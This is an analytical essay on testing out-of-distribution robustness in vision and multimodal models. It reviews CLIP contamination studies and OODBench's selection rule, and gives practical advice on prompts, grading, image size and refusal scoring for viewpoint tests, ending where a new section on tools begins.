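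## Checking whether a test lies outside the training data

Suppose a test contains a news photograph of a bus lying on its side after a crash. If a model's training data included that photograph, or a cropped copy of it, the test has sample contamination, and the model may answer correctly only because it memorized that photograph. If the training data lacked the photograph but included 500 others of buses on their sides, the test has domain contamination. The model can't have memorized the test photograph, but it was still trained on overturned buses.

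Deleting copies of the test images from the training data removes sample contamination but very little domain contamination. An evaluator can ignore domain contamination when claiming only that a model recognizes overturned buses, since the model does recognize them even if it trained on similar images, but not when claiming that the model copes with conditions it has never seen.

### Removing near copies

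CLIP became the main case in this dispute because it did so well on image sets designed to be OOD for ImageNet classifiers. When Alec Radford and colleagues introduced CLIP in 2021, they searched its training data for copies of images in 35 test sets. They found copies of about 2% of the images in the typical test set, and removing those images from the test rarely changed CLIP's accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. This is good evidence that memorized test images did not inflate the scores much. But they searched only for duplicates, so the result is not evidence about domain contamination.

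In 2022, Alex Fang and colleagues looked for the cause of CLIP's robustness by varying the amount of training data, its source, the use of captions and the training objective. In one experiment, they trained models on ImageNet photographs with their original Flickr captions and found them about as fragile as ordinary ImageNet classifiers. They concluded that the training distribution was the main cause and that the other factors contributed little. This left open whether CLIP had learned more general features from varied photographs or did well on sketches because it had trained on sketches.

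In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) retrained CLIP to test part of the second explanation. They used LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M without its internal near-duplicates, and measured the similarity of two images by comparing their features from a CLIP encoder. About 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, while 0.04% had them in ImageNet's training set.

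CLIP was also more accurate on test sketches that resembled its training images. It correctly classified 69% of the sketches that had copies in LAION, but only 35% of those whose closest match was poor. This correlation is hard to interpret because an odd or clumsy sketch may have few close matches and also be difficult to recognize. Retraining gave better evidence that similarity affects accuracy, since removing the 50 to 150 million training images most similar to the test sketches lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number at random.

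For the main experiment they removed far fewer images. They deleted a LAION image x if, for some test image t,

$$s(t, x) > \max_{z \in \text{ImageNet}} s(t, z)$$

where s is the similarity. If the closest ImageNet photograph to a test sketch of a dog has a similarity of 0.6, every LAION image with a higher similarity to that sketch has to go. What remains of LAION is no closer to the test than ImageNet is. They also added ImageNet's own training photographs to LAION, so that the closest permitted matches were the same in both.

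| Test set | Training images removed | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8,342,783 | 50.21 | 44.78 |
| ImageNet-R | 5,735,749 | 72.90 | 69.48 |
| ImageNet-A | 138,852 | 23.33 | 22.99 |
| ObjectNet | 266,025 | 43.99 | 43.73 |

The drops in accuracy were small. An ordinary ImageNet model that matched the retrained CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet would get roughly 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, about 30 points below CLIP's 44.78%. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that training images very similar to the test images explain little of CLIP's advantage, and suggested that CLIP learned more general features because its training data was large and diverse.

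After the researchers deleted the LAION images closest to a test sketch of a dog, the dataset still contained sketches of cats and other subjects. They said that they did not measure true OOD performance, which would require a classifier that could label every training image as inside or outside the sketch domain.

### Removing the drawings

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, built a classifier of this kind and repeated the experiment without the drawings. They did so in five steps:

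1. They labelled 19,000 random LAION images and 12,000 images from standard test sets as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Pictures with fine, realistic texture counted as natural, and pictures with flat or simplified texture counted as renditions. Collages and images consisting mainly of text were ambiguous.
2. They trained domain classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled LAION images. They set the thresholds so high that 98% of the images accepted into a group belonged there, as measured on separate validation images.
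3. They ran the classifiers on LAION-200M. This gave LAION-Natural, with about 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with about 16 million. They discarded everything else.
4. They used the same classifiers to clean the test sets, because several supposedly pure ones had at least 5% of their images from the wrong domain.
5. They trained CLIP models from scratch on 57 million images each, with different shares of renditions.

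The table gives each model's accuracy on the cleaned tests. The natural column shows average accuracy across five test sets, including ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, and the rendition column shows the average across seven, including ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

| 57 million training images | Natural tests (%) | Rendition tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural only | 39.72 | 17.81 |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 38.97 | 40.78 |
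| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.58 | 42.07 |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 36.99 | 39.58 |

The model trained on LAION-Natural, which excludes renditions, was less than half as accurate on renditions as the model trained on a random sample. It was slightly more accurate on photographs, so LAION-Natural was not simply a worse training set. With training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, its accuracy on most rendition tests stayed at about 0.4 times that of the random-sample model.

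The classifiers estimated that only about 8 to 14% of the random sample, or 4.5 to 8 million images, were renditions, yet a model trained on it scored within about a point of one trained on the set with 13 million. The sample's many ambiguous images, some of which contain drawn elements, may partly explain this. Still, a condition that makes up a small share of the training data can evidently be familiar enough to affect a model's score.

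On a second labelled set, only 95% of the images that the natural classifier accepted were natural. At that rate, LAION-Natural would contain nearly 3 million other images, including some drawings, so the 17.8% accuracy on renditions is probably a slight overestimate of what CLIP can do without drawings. This strengthens the main result. But 17.8% is still far above guessing. Models learn something about drawings from photographs alone, and those trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. The abstract therefore goes too far in describing web-scale training as creating "merely" an illusion of OOD generalization.

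### What changed between 2023 and 2024

The newer classifiers also showed that the 2023 experiment had removed only about a quarter of the clear renditions, such as drawings, from its LAION images, leaving roughly 12 million. After the experiment removed images close to any of six test sets, at least 6.4% of the remaining 187 million were clear renditions, compared with 7.9% before.

The 2023 measurement still holds, with near copies and very similar images accounting for about 5 points of CLIP's accuracy on sketches. But we can no longer conclude from it that the other 30 points came from a general ability to handle unfamiliar styles. Much of that advantage evidently came from other drawings in the training data, with different content but the same flat textures and outlines. Fang and colleagues had not specified why the training distribution mattered. At least for renditions, it mattered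 largely because it included the test condition.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the result to hold for larger datasets and other model types, partly because Fang and colleagues found that dataset size and training objective made little difference. That is reasonable, but their largest training set is small by current standards and they trained only one size of CLIP. A model trained on many more photographs might perform better without seeing drawings, even if it still does worse than a model that was also trained on drawings.

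### Nobody has removed the viewpoints

The 2024 experiment sorted images by texture, so a photograph of a chair lying on its side counted as natural. LAION-Natural can therefore contain as many unusual viewpoints as any other large sample of web photographs. The natural test sets included ObjectNet, which has rotated objects and odd camera positions. Accuracy on the natural tests held steady when drawings were removed from the training data, but this does not show whether CLIP can recognize an object from a viewpoint missing from its training data.

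The 2023 ObjectNet result adds only a little. LAION was not noticeably more similar to ObjectNet than ImageNet was, so the procedure removed only 0.13% of the training images, and accuracy hardly changed. Near copies therefore don't explain CLIP's score on ObjectNet. But many other photographs of overturned chairs could have stayed in the training data. The similarity measure may also be poor at finding them, because it mostly reflects content and style. By that measure, a photograph of an overturned chair in a kitchen could be more similar to one of an upright chair in the same kitchen than to one of an overturned chair in a garden.

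No published study seems to have filtered web data by viewpoint and retrained a model on the rest, but filtering by a property other than style is possible. *Less is More* (2023) used a text detector to remove images containing writing, about 40% of a collection of 1.1 billion captioned images. It then trained CLIP on the remaining 0.7 billion for the same number of steps as on the full collection.

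Viewpoint is harder to filter than writing. The filter would have to find each object, estimate the camera's position relative to it, and compare that with how people usually photograph that kind of object, since an overhead view is ordinary for a plate but unusual for a bus. Rare conditions also make leaks more serious. If a collection contains 20,000 overhead pictures of buses and the filter catches 95% of them, 1,000 remain, and nobody knows whether that is few enough. A stricter filter would catch more but would also discard many ordinary pictures. The rendition study made this tradeoff, keeping 28% of LAION-200M as natural when its default setting would have kept 61%.

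Mayilvahanan and colleagues think their method would work for other domains, given a small labelled set that separates the two conditions, and they expect the same finding there, though some shifts may be hard to define. The finding is less certain to hold for viewpoint than for drawings. A model that has seen no overhead buses may have seen thousands of overhead cars and trucks, and the grid experiments with rendered cars suggest that such combinations help. Removing every overhead picture of every vehicle would be a much harsher test than removing only the buses, and the two tests could give quite different results.

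An experiment by Abbas and Deny suggests that CLIP may have seen rotated objects in training. Prompts containing words such as "flipped" and "upside-down" improved its accuracy on objects in unusual poses but lowered it on upright ones. The words could have this effect only if CLIP had learned what flipped things look like, presumably from captioned pictures of them. The experiment can't show how many such pictures there were, or of which objects, but evaluators can easily run the same check on any contrastive model.

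### Ranking the evidence for a closed model

Outsiders can't search or filter the training data of GPT, Claude or Gemini, so they have to rely on indirect evidence that a test condition was new. The table lists the options by strength of evidence.

| Evidence | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining a model without the condition | Both copies and the condition, for the retrained model, apart from filter errors | Whether the closed model saw the condition |
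| Searching an open corpus as a stand-in | That the condition is common on the public web | Rare examples, and private, licensed or generated data |
| Images made after the training cutoff | Copies of the test images | Older images of the same condition |
| A condition that is implausible on the web | Large numbers of examples collected by accident | Examples that a developer made on purpose |
| Distance between image features | That the test as a whole resembles the reference collection, according to one encoder | Small groups of similar images in that collection |
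| Failure of the model | That the model handles the condition reliably | Whether the condition was new, difficult or badly labelled |

**Retraining.** Only the developer can retrain a closed model with overhead images of buses removed from the training data, but an outsider can do this with an open model. If the open model fails the test when trained without those images and passes when trained with them, a closed model that passes probably also depends on having seen such images. This is an argument by analogy, and it gets weaker the more the two models differ in size and training.

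**Searching.** A corpus search is more informative when it finds something. If LAION contains many overturned buses, any model trained on a broad crawl of the web has almost certainly seen some. Finding none is weaker evidence. If an evaluator inspects n random pictures of buses and none of them is from above, the true share p could still be as high as the value that solves

$$(1 - p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

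at 95% confidence. After 3,000 pictures with no overhead view, the share could be 0.1%. In a corpus with a million pictures of buses, that would be 1,000 overhead ones. Searching the captions instead is faster but misses most cases, because few people write "seen from above" under a picture of a bus. Searching by image similarity helps if the evaluator starts from several pictures of the condition, with different objects and backgrounds.

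**New images.** A photograph taken last week can't be in the training data of a model whose training ended last month, provided that the cutoff covers every stage of training, including any later fine-tuning. New images rank fairly high because they make it nearly certain that the model hasn't seen the test images, but they don't show whether it has seen the condition. A model tested on a new photograph of a bus on its side may have trained on older pictures of overturned buses. New images can also expose memorization. If a model gets 90% on published photographs of overturned vehicles and 80% on new ones, copies in the training data may explain the difference, as long as the new set is no harder. ImageNet-V2 showed how easily an attempt to match difficulty can go wrong.

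**Implausible conditions.** An evaluator can choose conditions that hardly anybody would photograph, such as a piano from directly below. Judging that such photos are rare depends on the evaluator's knowledge of the web, though a corpus search can check it. But a developer can render these conditions as easily as an evaluator can, for instance by using public 3D models and random angles, and neither the judgement nor the search can rule out training images made this way.

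Feature distance depends on the encoder and can miss familiar examples in a large corpus, as the case of LAION-C showed. An evaluator who uses it for viewpoints should first check that it increases when the camera moves around an object and nothing else changes.

**Model failure.** A wrong answer is the weakest evidence that a condition was new. Michalkiewicz and colleagues found that CLIP failed to match nearly all the accidental views of products to the right names. They then trained a simple classifier on CLIP's features for 80% of the objects and tested it on the rest. It correctly classified at least 63% of the product renderings in each of the two groups of unstable views. CLIP's features had retained a good deal of information about these objects, and much of the failure came from matching the features to names, which an evaluator could not have learned from the answers alone.

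### OODBench and its selection rule

*OODBench* relies on model failure more than its statistics suggest. Lin and colleagues wanted images that are out-of-distribution for vision-language models whose training data they could not see. They took labelled photographs of everyday scenes from the COCO and LVIS datasets, and of streets from nuScenes and Cityscapes. They then used two contrastive models, CLIP and BLIP-2, to score how well each image matched the name of each object labelled in it.

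Write S(x, c) for the score of image x with category c. A model flags the pair as OOD if

$$S(x,c) < 0.05 \qquad \text{or} \qquad S(x,c) < \max_{c' \neq c} S(x,c')$$

so either the match is weak or another category matches better. If only one of the two models flags the pair, it goes into the easy set, OOD-S. If both do, it goes into the hard set, OOD-H. Lin and colleagues checked samples of the result by hand.

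Taken literally, the second condition would flag nearly everything in a picture with many objects. If a photograph shows a person, a table and a book, only one can have the highest score, so the other two would count as OOD. The software probably didn't apply the rule this literally, because lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 cut the hard set for nuScenes from 9,882 questions to 4,274. That change would have made little difference if the second condition were already flagging almost everything.

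The benchmark has about 20,000 image-category pairs, not the 40,000 stated in the abstract. Each pair comes with two questions, such as "Does this image contain a book?" and "Does this image not contain a book?", and the counts in the results are of questions, not pairs.

| | Ordinary pairs (%) | OOD-S (%) | OOD-H (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 91.12 | 71.78 | 63.54 |
| GPT-4o | 91.95 | 73.37 | 65.13 |

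These versions are old now, but the drops are large, and raw accuracy understates them because guessing scores 50% on yes-or-no questions. After correcting for guessing, GPT-4o falls from 84% on the ordinary pairs to 30% on the hard set. On the hard pairs from LVIS, Gemini scored 35.18% and GPT-4o scored 41.69%, both worse than guessing. A model that consistently overlooks an object gets both of its questions wrong, so scores below 50% would be expected if the models often failed to notice the object, though wrong labels would have the same effect.

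### A low score does not mean a rare picture

Lin and colleagues justify the selection with a result about contrastive training. If a model trained in this way were perfect, its score would be

$$f^*(x,c) = \tau \log \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c)} + b(x)$$

where p(c | x) is the probability of caption c for image x, p(c) is how common the caption is overall, τ is a constant, and b(x) is the same for every caption of that image. The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information between image and caption. It measures how much more likely the caption becomes once one has seen the image.

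The formula is correct under their assumptions, but it doesn't measure novelty. Suppose 1% of training captions mention a book, but only 0.2% of captions for one kind of living room do, because people describe the room and not the shelf. The ratio is 0.2, so its logarithm is negative and the pair of living room and book gets a low score. The score would be the same whether such living rooms made up a tenth of the training images or a millionth.

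The reverse case is worse for a viewpoint test. If a billion training images include only 50 overhead photographs of buses, and all 50 captions mention a bus, the ratio is high. A perfect scorer would treat the rare overhead bus as in-distribution and the book in an ordinary living room as OOD. Real scorers make mistakes, probably more often on rare pictures, so some of the flagged pairs may show unfamiliar things, but the theory gives no way to tell which ones.

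Lin and colleagues would partly accept this, since their definition of OOD covers two kinds of object. One kind appears in the image but has little to do with its main subject, like the book. The other is an unusual-looking variant of an object, such as a skateboard shaped like a cake. The variant is a changed condition in the sense that matters for robustness. A book on a shelf is a familiar sight, but it tests whether a model notices things that captions leave out, which is useful to know about a driving system.

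### The statistical case for novelty

Lin and colleagues counted how often the flagged pairs overlapped with the training data of 50 open VLMs. They chose models that had trained on COCO and whose training datasets were publicly listed. The benchmark uses COCO's validation images, but the models had mostly trained on its training images, so the researchers applied the same selection rule to the training images. They then checked the captions, conversations and other text that each model had received with those images, and counted a pair as overlapping if any of this text named the object. They were confident that the overlap was at most 5% for 49 of the 50 models, and at most 2% for 27 of them. From the 49 of 50 result, they infer that the data would be OOD for about 89% or more of comparable models.

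The models had trained on these same images, with the objects visible in them, so "no overlap" means only that the text didn't mention the objects. The selection rule had picked objects that captions were unlikely to mention, and the check confirmed that they didn't. The check also covered only the text attached to COCO's images, and a model could have learned from millions of other pictures of books in its data. The inference to other models is also weak because it treats the 50 models as independent, when many are different sizes of the same design, including seven from InternVL2.5.

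Lin and colleagues next showed that the flagged pairs from COCO's training images and those from its validation images have almost the same distribution. They measured the distance between the two in a feature space and compared it with the distances between random halves of the training pairs. The upper end of their estimate was $4.21 \times 10^{-4}$, just under their tolerance of $4.47 \times 10^{-4}$. They needed this step to apply the overlap result to the benchmark. But it also means that the benchmark's images, at least those from COCO, look like images these models had trained on, which is evidence that the images themselves were familiar.

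The training data for GPT-4o and Gemini was not available to check, so the evaluation used accuracy instead. Both models did significantly worse on the flagged pairs than on ordinary ones, and randomly reassigning the labels "ordinary" and "OOD" 2,000 times never produced a drop as large as the real one. The drops were also similar to the average drop of two open models, InternVL2-8B and InternVL2.5-8B, where "similar" meant within about 7 percentage points. Any sufficiently difficult set of questions could pass both tests. The results show that the closed models and two related open models did worse on the flagged pairs, which could happen whatever their training data contained.

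### Unfamiliar or merely difficult

Lin and colleagues anticipated the objection that their pairs are just hard examples, so they built a set of hard examples for comparison. They ran an object detector over COCO and kept the objects with the lowest confidence scores. Nine VLMs then answered questions about both sets.

| Model | OOD-H from COCO (%) | Hard examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 74.45 | 56.74 |
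| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 76.57 | 62.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 78.28 | 64.27 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 82.02 | 72.09 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 77.67 | 72.88 |
| GPT-4o | 70.53 | 82.49 |
| InternVL2-8B | 65.18 | 85.12 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 79.70 | 85.38 |
| Gemini | 66.80 | 85.90 |

Five of the nine models did worse on the hard examples, and four did worse on OOD-H. The drops on OOD-H also varied less between models, and models with a large drop on one set tended to have a smaller one on the other, though with nine models that correlation (−0.65) could be chance. The two sets share only 206 pairs, about 4% of the 5,079 in the full hard set from COCO. (The paper prints this as 0.0406%, having added a percent sign to a fraction.)

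These results show that the two selection methods find different images, but not that either set is unfamiliar to the models. Detector uncertainty and low scores from a contrastive model are two ways of finding difficult objects, and they would likely pick different ones. The drops on OOD-H could be more even because small background objects are hard for every VLM, while the difficulty of the detector's uncertain cases depends more on the details of each model.

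Lin and colleagues tried selecting pairs with one to four scoring models. VLMs were most accurate on the pairs selected by a single scoring model, less accurate with two, and mostly more accurate again with three. Lin and colleagues chose two because they took lower accuracy as a sign that the pairs were closer to what is OOD for VLMs. A benchmark tuned this way will be difficult, so its difficulty isn't evidence that its contents are new.

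Step-by-step prompting also suggests that the hard set is difficult rather than outside the training data, at least for Gemini. Its score on the hard set rose from 63.54% to 73.45% when it was prompted to analyze the image in steps, so it could recognize many objects it had missed. The same prompt made GPT-4o worse on both the hard set and ordinary pairs, so this evidence is mixed.

Two simple checks would better distinguish between the explanations. An evaluator could crop and enlarge each object and repeat the question. A large recovery in accuracy would suggest that the object had been too small or too far from the center of attention. People could also answer the same questions without a time limit, which would expose wrong labels and objects that can't be seen.

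An evaluator could check the selection method against a known answer, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues released their training sets and trained CLIP models. Drawings are almost entirely new to the model trained on LAION-Natural but familiar to the one trained with 13 million renditions. The evaluator could use each model to score the same drawings and photographs. If the method detects unfamiliarity, the LAION-Natural model should flag many more drawings than the other model, and both should flag about the same number of photographs with a book in the background. If even the LAION-Natural model flags background books more often than drawings, the method is mostly finding objects that captions leave out.

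## Designing the test for a frontier multimodal model

An evaluator who can't see a closed model's training data still controls the images, the question, the settings and the scoring. Any of these can shift a score by several points, which may create a false viewpoint effect or hide a real one. The table lists the steps in order, with an error to avoid at each.

| Step | What to do | Error to avoid | Effect of the error on apparent robustness |
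|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim | Write down which result would support it | Choosing the claim after seeing the scores | Inflates |
| 2. Choose the factor and range | For example, camera height from 20 to 80 degrees | Stopping before the difficult angles | Inflates |
| 3. Make matched pairs | Move the camera and keep everything else the same | Letting the object shrink in the unusual pictures | Deflates |
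| 4. Fix the prompt and scoring | Try them out on separate objects | Offering wrong options that are easy to rule out | Inflates |
| 5. Run | Mix both conditions in random order | Testing one condition before a model update and the other after it | Either |
| 6. Analyse | Count every picture and resample by object | Leaving out pictures on which the model declined to answer | Usually inflates |
| 7. Report | Give every prompt and setting tried | Giving only the prompt with the smallest gap | Inflates |

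The first three steps are much the same for a classifier. Steps 4 to 6 take more work for a model that replies in words than for a classifier, which has no prompt and picks its answer from a fixed list.

### Free naming, options, or yes and no

The evaluator can ask the model to name the object, choose from a list, or say whether the picture shows a teapot. *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation* (2025) favors multiple choice because open-ended answers are hard to mark accurately, but the format can change which model scores higher.

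In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same 31,250 ImageNet pictures. In one task, the models named the object freely, and a text encoder matched each answer to the nearest class name. In another, the prompt listed all 1,000 classes, and only an exact match counted. The table shows the results for four of the models.

| Model | Free naming (% correct) | Choice from 1,000 names (% correct) |
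|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.9 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 68.7 | 63.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 62.0 | 43.4 |
| InternVL3.5 | 59.2 | 64.1 |

LLaVA-OneVision beat InternVL3.5 by 2.8 points when the models named classes freely, but lost by 20.7 points when they were given a list of classes to choose from. Some of LLaVA-OneVision's errors in the second test were answers that weren't on the list. Matching those answers to the nearest listed class raised its score from 43.4% to 52.7%.

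Kisel and colleagues also tried four options per picture. Accuracy was 10 to 15% lower when the wrong options were classes that another network often confuses with the right one than when they were random. Random options are a particular problem in a viewpoint test. If the choices are teapot, bicycle, giraffe and piano, a glimpse of the spout is enough to pick the teapot from any angle. Accuracy will then be near 100% in both conditions, and the gap between them will disappear.

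Yes-or-no questions inflate scores more, because guessing is right 50% of the time and a model that tends to say yes does well whenever the object is present. The correct answer needs to be no for half of them.

Free naming is the better main task for testing robustness to viewpoint, because the question contains no hint about the object. A second, multiple-choice run with four similar options can help explain the failures. If a model can't name a colander seen from below but chooses "colander" over "sieve", "bowl" and "lampshade", it has probably recognized some of the shape but failed to produce the name.

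### The wording of the prompt

Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, wrote the same questions in 48 formats. The formats differed only in the option labels (A, a, 1 or I), the punctuation around them and the separator between options. They also rotated the options to cancel out any position preference. On one dataset, changing the format moved LLaVA-OneVision from second-lowest of seven models to first, with a difference in accuracy of nearly 50 points.

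The software that splits text into tokens, the units a language model processes, is part of the cause. It can merge a bracket and a letter into the single token "(A", so the plain "A" the model should answer with never appears in its input. Several of the models did much worse when this happened.

Newer models' scores vary less with format. GPT-5.2-mini scored between 67.6% and 71.8%, and GPT-5.2-nano between 57.2% and 61.4%. The mini model scored higher in all 48 formats, so its ten-point lead doesn't depend on punctuation, though a three-point lead might.

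The prompt should be worded identically for ordinary and unusual pictures. The evaluator can choose the wording using upright pictures of objects that aren't in the test, then repeat the test with two or three other wordings and report all the results.

The prompt also shouldn't name the test or mention unusual poses. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found in *Mirage* that naming a dataset raised accuracy significantly, perhaps because the models had learned its patterns or seen leaked questions. Abbas and Deny's experiment with CLIP suggests that hints about unusual poses shrink the gap.

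### Marking the answers

Scoring can go wrong even when the answer is a single letter. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) tested models on questions about videos. One benchmark's official scoring program gave a run 17.3%, while a more permissive program gave the same answers 50.8%. Of the 868 answers, 562 were a letter in parentheses, a format the official program didn't accept.

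A person or another model has to judge free-form answers. Piercy and colleagues had two models grade the same answers on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average ratings differed by up to 14.7 points. When they reduced the ratings to right or wrong, the scores still differed by up to 11.9 points. Yet each grader was very consistent across three runs, with a typical standard deviation of 0.03 points. Rerunning a grader therefore doesn't show whether it is too strict or too lenient.

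Suppose a grader accepts a share a of the right answers and a share b of the wrong ones. A true accuracy of p then becomes

$$p' = a\,p + b\,(1-p)$$

If a and b are the same in both conditions, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by a − b. With a = 0.95 and b = 0.10, a true gap of 20 points gives a measured gap of 17.

The error is worse if unusual views lead to vaguer answers, such as "a metal kitchen item", and the grader accepts many of them. If the true accuracies are 90% and 70%, and b is 0.10 for ordinary views but 0.30 for unusual ones, the measured accuracies are 86.5% and 75.5%, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 11.

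To guard against this, the evaluator can write a list of accepted names for each object before the run and use a grader only for answers that aren't on it. The grader's input shouldn't reveal which viewpoint an answer came from. People should check a sample of the grader's decisions from each condition separately, because an overall rate of agreement would hide a difference in b.

### Image size

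A multimodal model's software often resizes an image before the model processes it, and outsiders may not know the final size. Resizing can have a large effect, as it did when Saxena and colleagues enlarged their images. Some evaluators also shrink the images themselves. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) resized its test images to 224 × 224 pixels before sending them to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout.

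Shrinking images can remove more detail from one viewpoint than from another. A floor lamp 160 cm tall with a shade 40 cm wide might fill 60% of the height of a side view, or 134 of 224 pixels. From directly above at the same distance, the shade is about 34 pixels wide. A failure on the overhead picture could come from the lost detail rather than the viewpoint.

When changing the viewpoint, the evaluator can keep the camera at the same distance from the object, which might suit someone who uses a ceiling camera, or move it so that the object fills the same share of the image. Only the second option separates the effect of viewpoint from the effect of the object's size in the image. Either way, the evaluator should send every image at the same pixel dimensions, preferably dimensions that the developer's documentation says the software won't change.

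### Thinking time, repeated runs and model updates

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and the evaluator can limit its length. More reasoning helps with some visual tasks and hurts with others. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) varied the limit for two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, on pictures of objects built from colored blocks. Average accuracy at counting the colors rose from 49.0% without reasoning to 59.2% with 2,048 tokens. With 4,096 tokens, average accuracy fell from 37.4% to 19.8% at counting the blocks and from 51.5% to 45.8% at matching an object to its flat projections. The reasoning runs also used a longer prompt that split the task into steps, so the wording may account for some of these changes.

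Usual and unusual viewpoints need the same token limit, and the evaluator should count the answers that the limit cuts off. Unusual viewpoints may need longer reasoning, and if those answers run out of tokens more often, the accuracy gap will look larger than it is.

A model can also give different answers to the same picture on different runs. In Piercy and colleagues' work, one run without video scored 50.8% on a benchmark where the average of five runs was 49.4%. If each unusual picture is sent only once, a gap of about a point could therefore arise by chance. Three to five runs per picture reduce this noise, but they aren't a substitute for testing more objects. When resampling by object to get a confidence interval, the evaluator should keep all of an object's runs together.

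Developers can also change a model without changing the name customers use. Asadi and colleagues give a dated identifier for Claude Opus 4.5, which is better than a name that always points to the latest version. Even then, the software that resizes images or filters requests might change. If the evaluator mixes the two conditions in random order, an update affects both about equally. To detect an update, the evaluator can send the same 200 pictures twice on the first day and again on the last. If 3% of answers differ between the first two runs but 12% differ between the first day and the last, the system has probably changed, and the scores don't describe a single version of it.

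### Answers given without looking

A model can often work out the answer from the question alone. Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six benchmarks without telling the models, and found that four frontier models kept 70 to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. Some of this accuracy comes from guessing. On the four-option questions of MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 got 47.9% right without images and 76.0% with them, so it kept 63% of its score. After correcting both scores for chance, the figure is 45%, which is still high for a test of vision.

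The evaluator has to run this control on the test's own questions because the result varies widely by domain. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), access to the image added between 1.2 and 77.3 points of accuracy across ten domains.

Telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess can underestimate how well it answers without the image. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 did worse in most categories with this instruction than when they left the image out without saying so. Leaving it out silently can also give an underestimate, because a model that asks for the missing image gets no credit for an answer it could have guessed. The evaluator should run both tests and use the higher score as the baseline for visual gain.

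A model that can answer correctly without the image may still use the image when it has one, and the answer alone doesn't show whether it did. *Mirage Probes* (2026) therefore treats the comparison between answers with and without the image only as a proxy. A mismatched image provides more direct evidence. For example, the evaluator can show a colander with a question written for a teapot and include both names among the options. A model that uses the picture should switch to "colander".

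*Detect Before You Leap* (2026) tested models with unrelated, blank, and noisy images, and used GPT-4o mini to judge whether each reply mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. Its basic prompt told models to answer multiple-choice questions with only a letter. A model that follows this instruction can't point out that the image doesn't match the question, so a control for this behavior should allow a full sentence.

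Shuffling the options detects a preference for a position and little else. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?*, the right answer to one set of questions was always the third of five options, and Gemma4-31B scored 100% without images by choosing the third every time. Shuffling would have exposed this. But in Piercy and colleagues' tests, the wording of the options gave away answers in any order. Gemini 3.6 Flash kept about half of its accuracy without the video, and shuffling changed its scores by at most 1.3 points.

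Asadi and colleagues go further and delete every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image. This removed about three quarters of the questions in three benchmarks and changed the model ranking on two. The method also deletes good questions when a model guesses the right answer. Three models guessing independently among four options would eliminate $1 - 0.75^3$, or 58%, of a test with no textual hints. On the 428 questions left in MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook GPT-5.1 by 68.2% to 67.1%, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

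A viewpoint test can avoid most of these problems by using the same question, "What is the main object?", for every picture. The text then gives no clue about which object is shown, so a model without the picture can do no better than name the most common category.

### Refusals

Before the run, an evaluator has to decide which views show enough of an object for a model to identify it. "I can't tell" may be the best answer when the camera sees only a teapot's flat base, but it is a failure when the whole teapot is visible from above.

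*MMOOC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of more than 41,000 image-question pairs built around this distinction. Some questions have no answer in the image, for example because the object is hidden or doesn't exist, and the model should decline them. Others are misleading but still answerable, such as a question that wrongly calls a photograph a Picasso painting and then asks what is in the center. For unanswerable questions, the score averages the refusal rate and a rating of the reasons given. For answerable ones, it averages accuracy and a similar rating.

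Averaging the published scores over the categories of open-ended questions shows why the benchmark needs both kinds:

| Model | Questions to decline | Questions to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.7 | 73.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 48.3 | 83.1 |

Gemma was better at declining to answer and Qwen was better at answering, so a test with only one kind of question would have produced a clear but misleading winner. Instructions also affect this balance. A prompt that encouraged refusal made Qwen3-VL-8B better at declining but reduced its correct answers to answerable questions. Scores also varied with answer format. On answerable questions with a misleading premise, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 88.3 when the answer was yes or no and 21.8 when it was open-ended.

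MMOOC's scores don't carry over to changes in viewpoint, because its shifts are mostly in the question's wording. Zhu and colleagues kept a question only if GPT-4o, o1 and o3 agreed on whether it was answerable. They then scored the same three models on those questions, so the selection may have favored them.

A viewpoint test can treat a view as answerable if people can name the object when given unlimited time. On answerable views, a refusal doesn't count as correct, but the report should list refusals separately from wrong names, since a cautious system may be safer than one that guesses. Views where people can't name the object go into a separate group, where refusing is correct.

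Leaving refusals out of the accuracy calculation can hide most of the gap between ordinary and out-of-distribution images. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 ordinary pictures correctly, gets 8 wrong and declines 2. On 100 answerable overhead pictures, it gets 70 right and 10 wrong, and declines 20. Accuracy falls by 20 points, from 90% to 70%, if every picture is counted, but by only 4.3 points, from 91.8% to 87.5%, if refusals are excluded.

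### With and without tools

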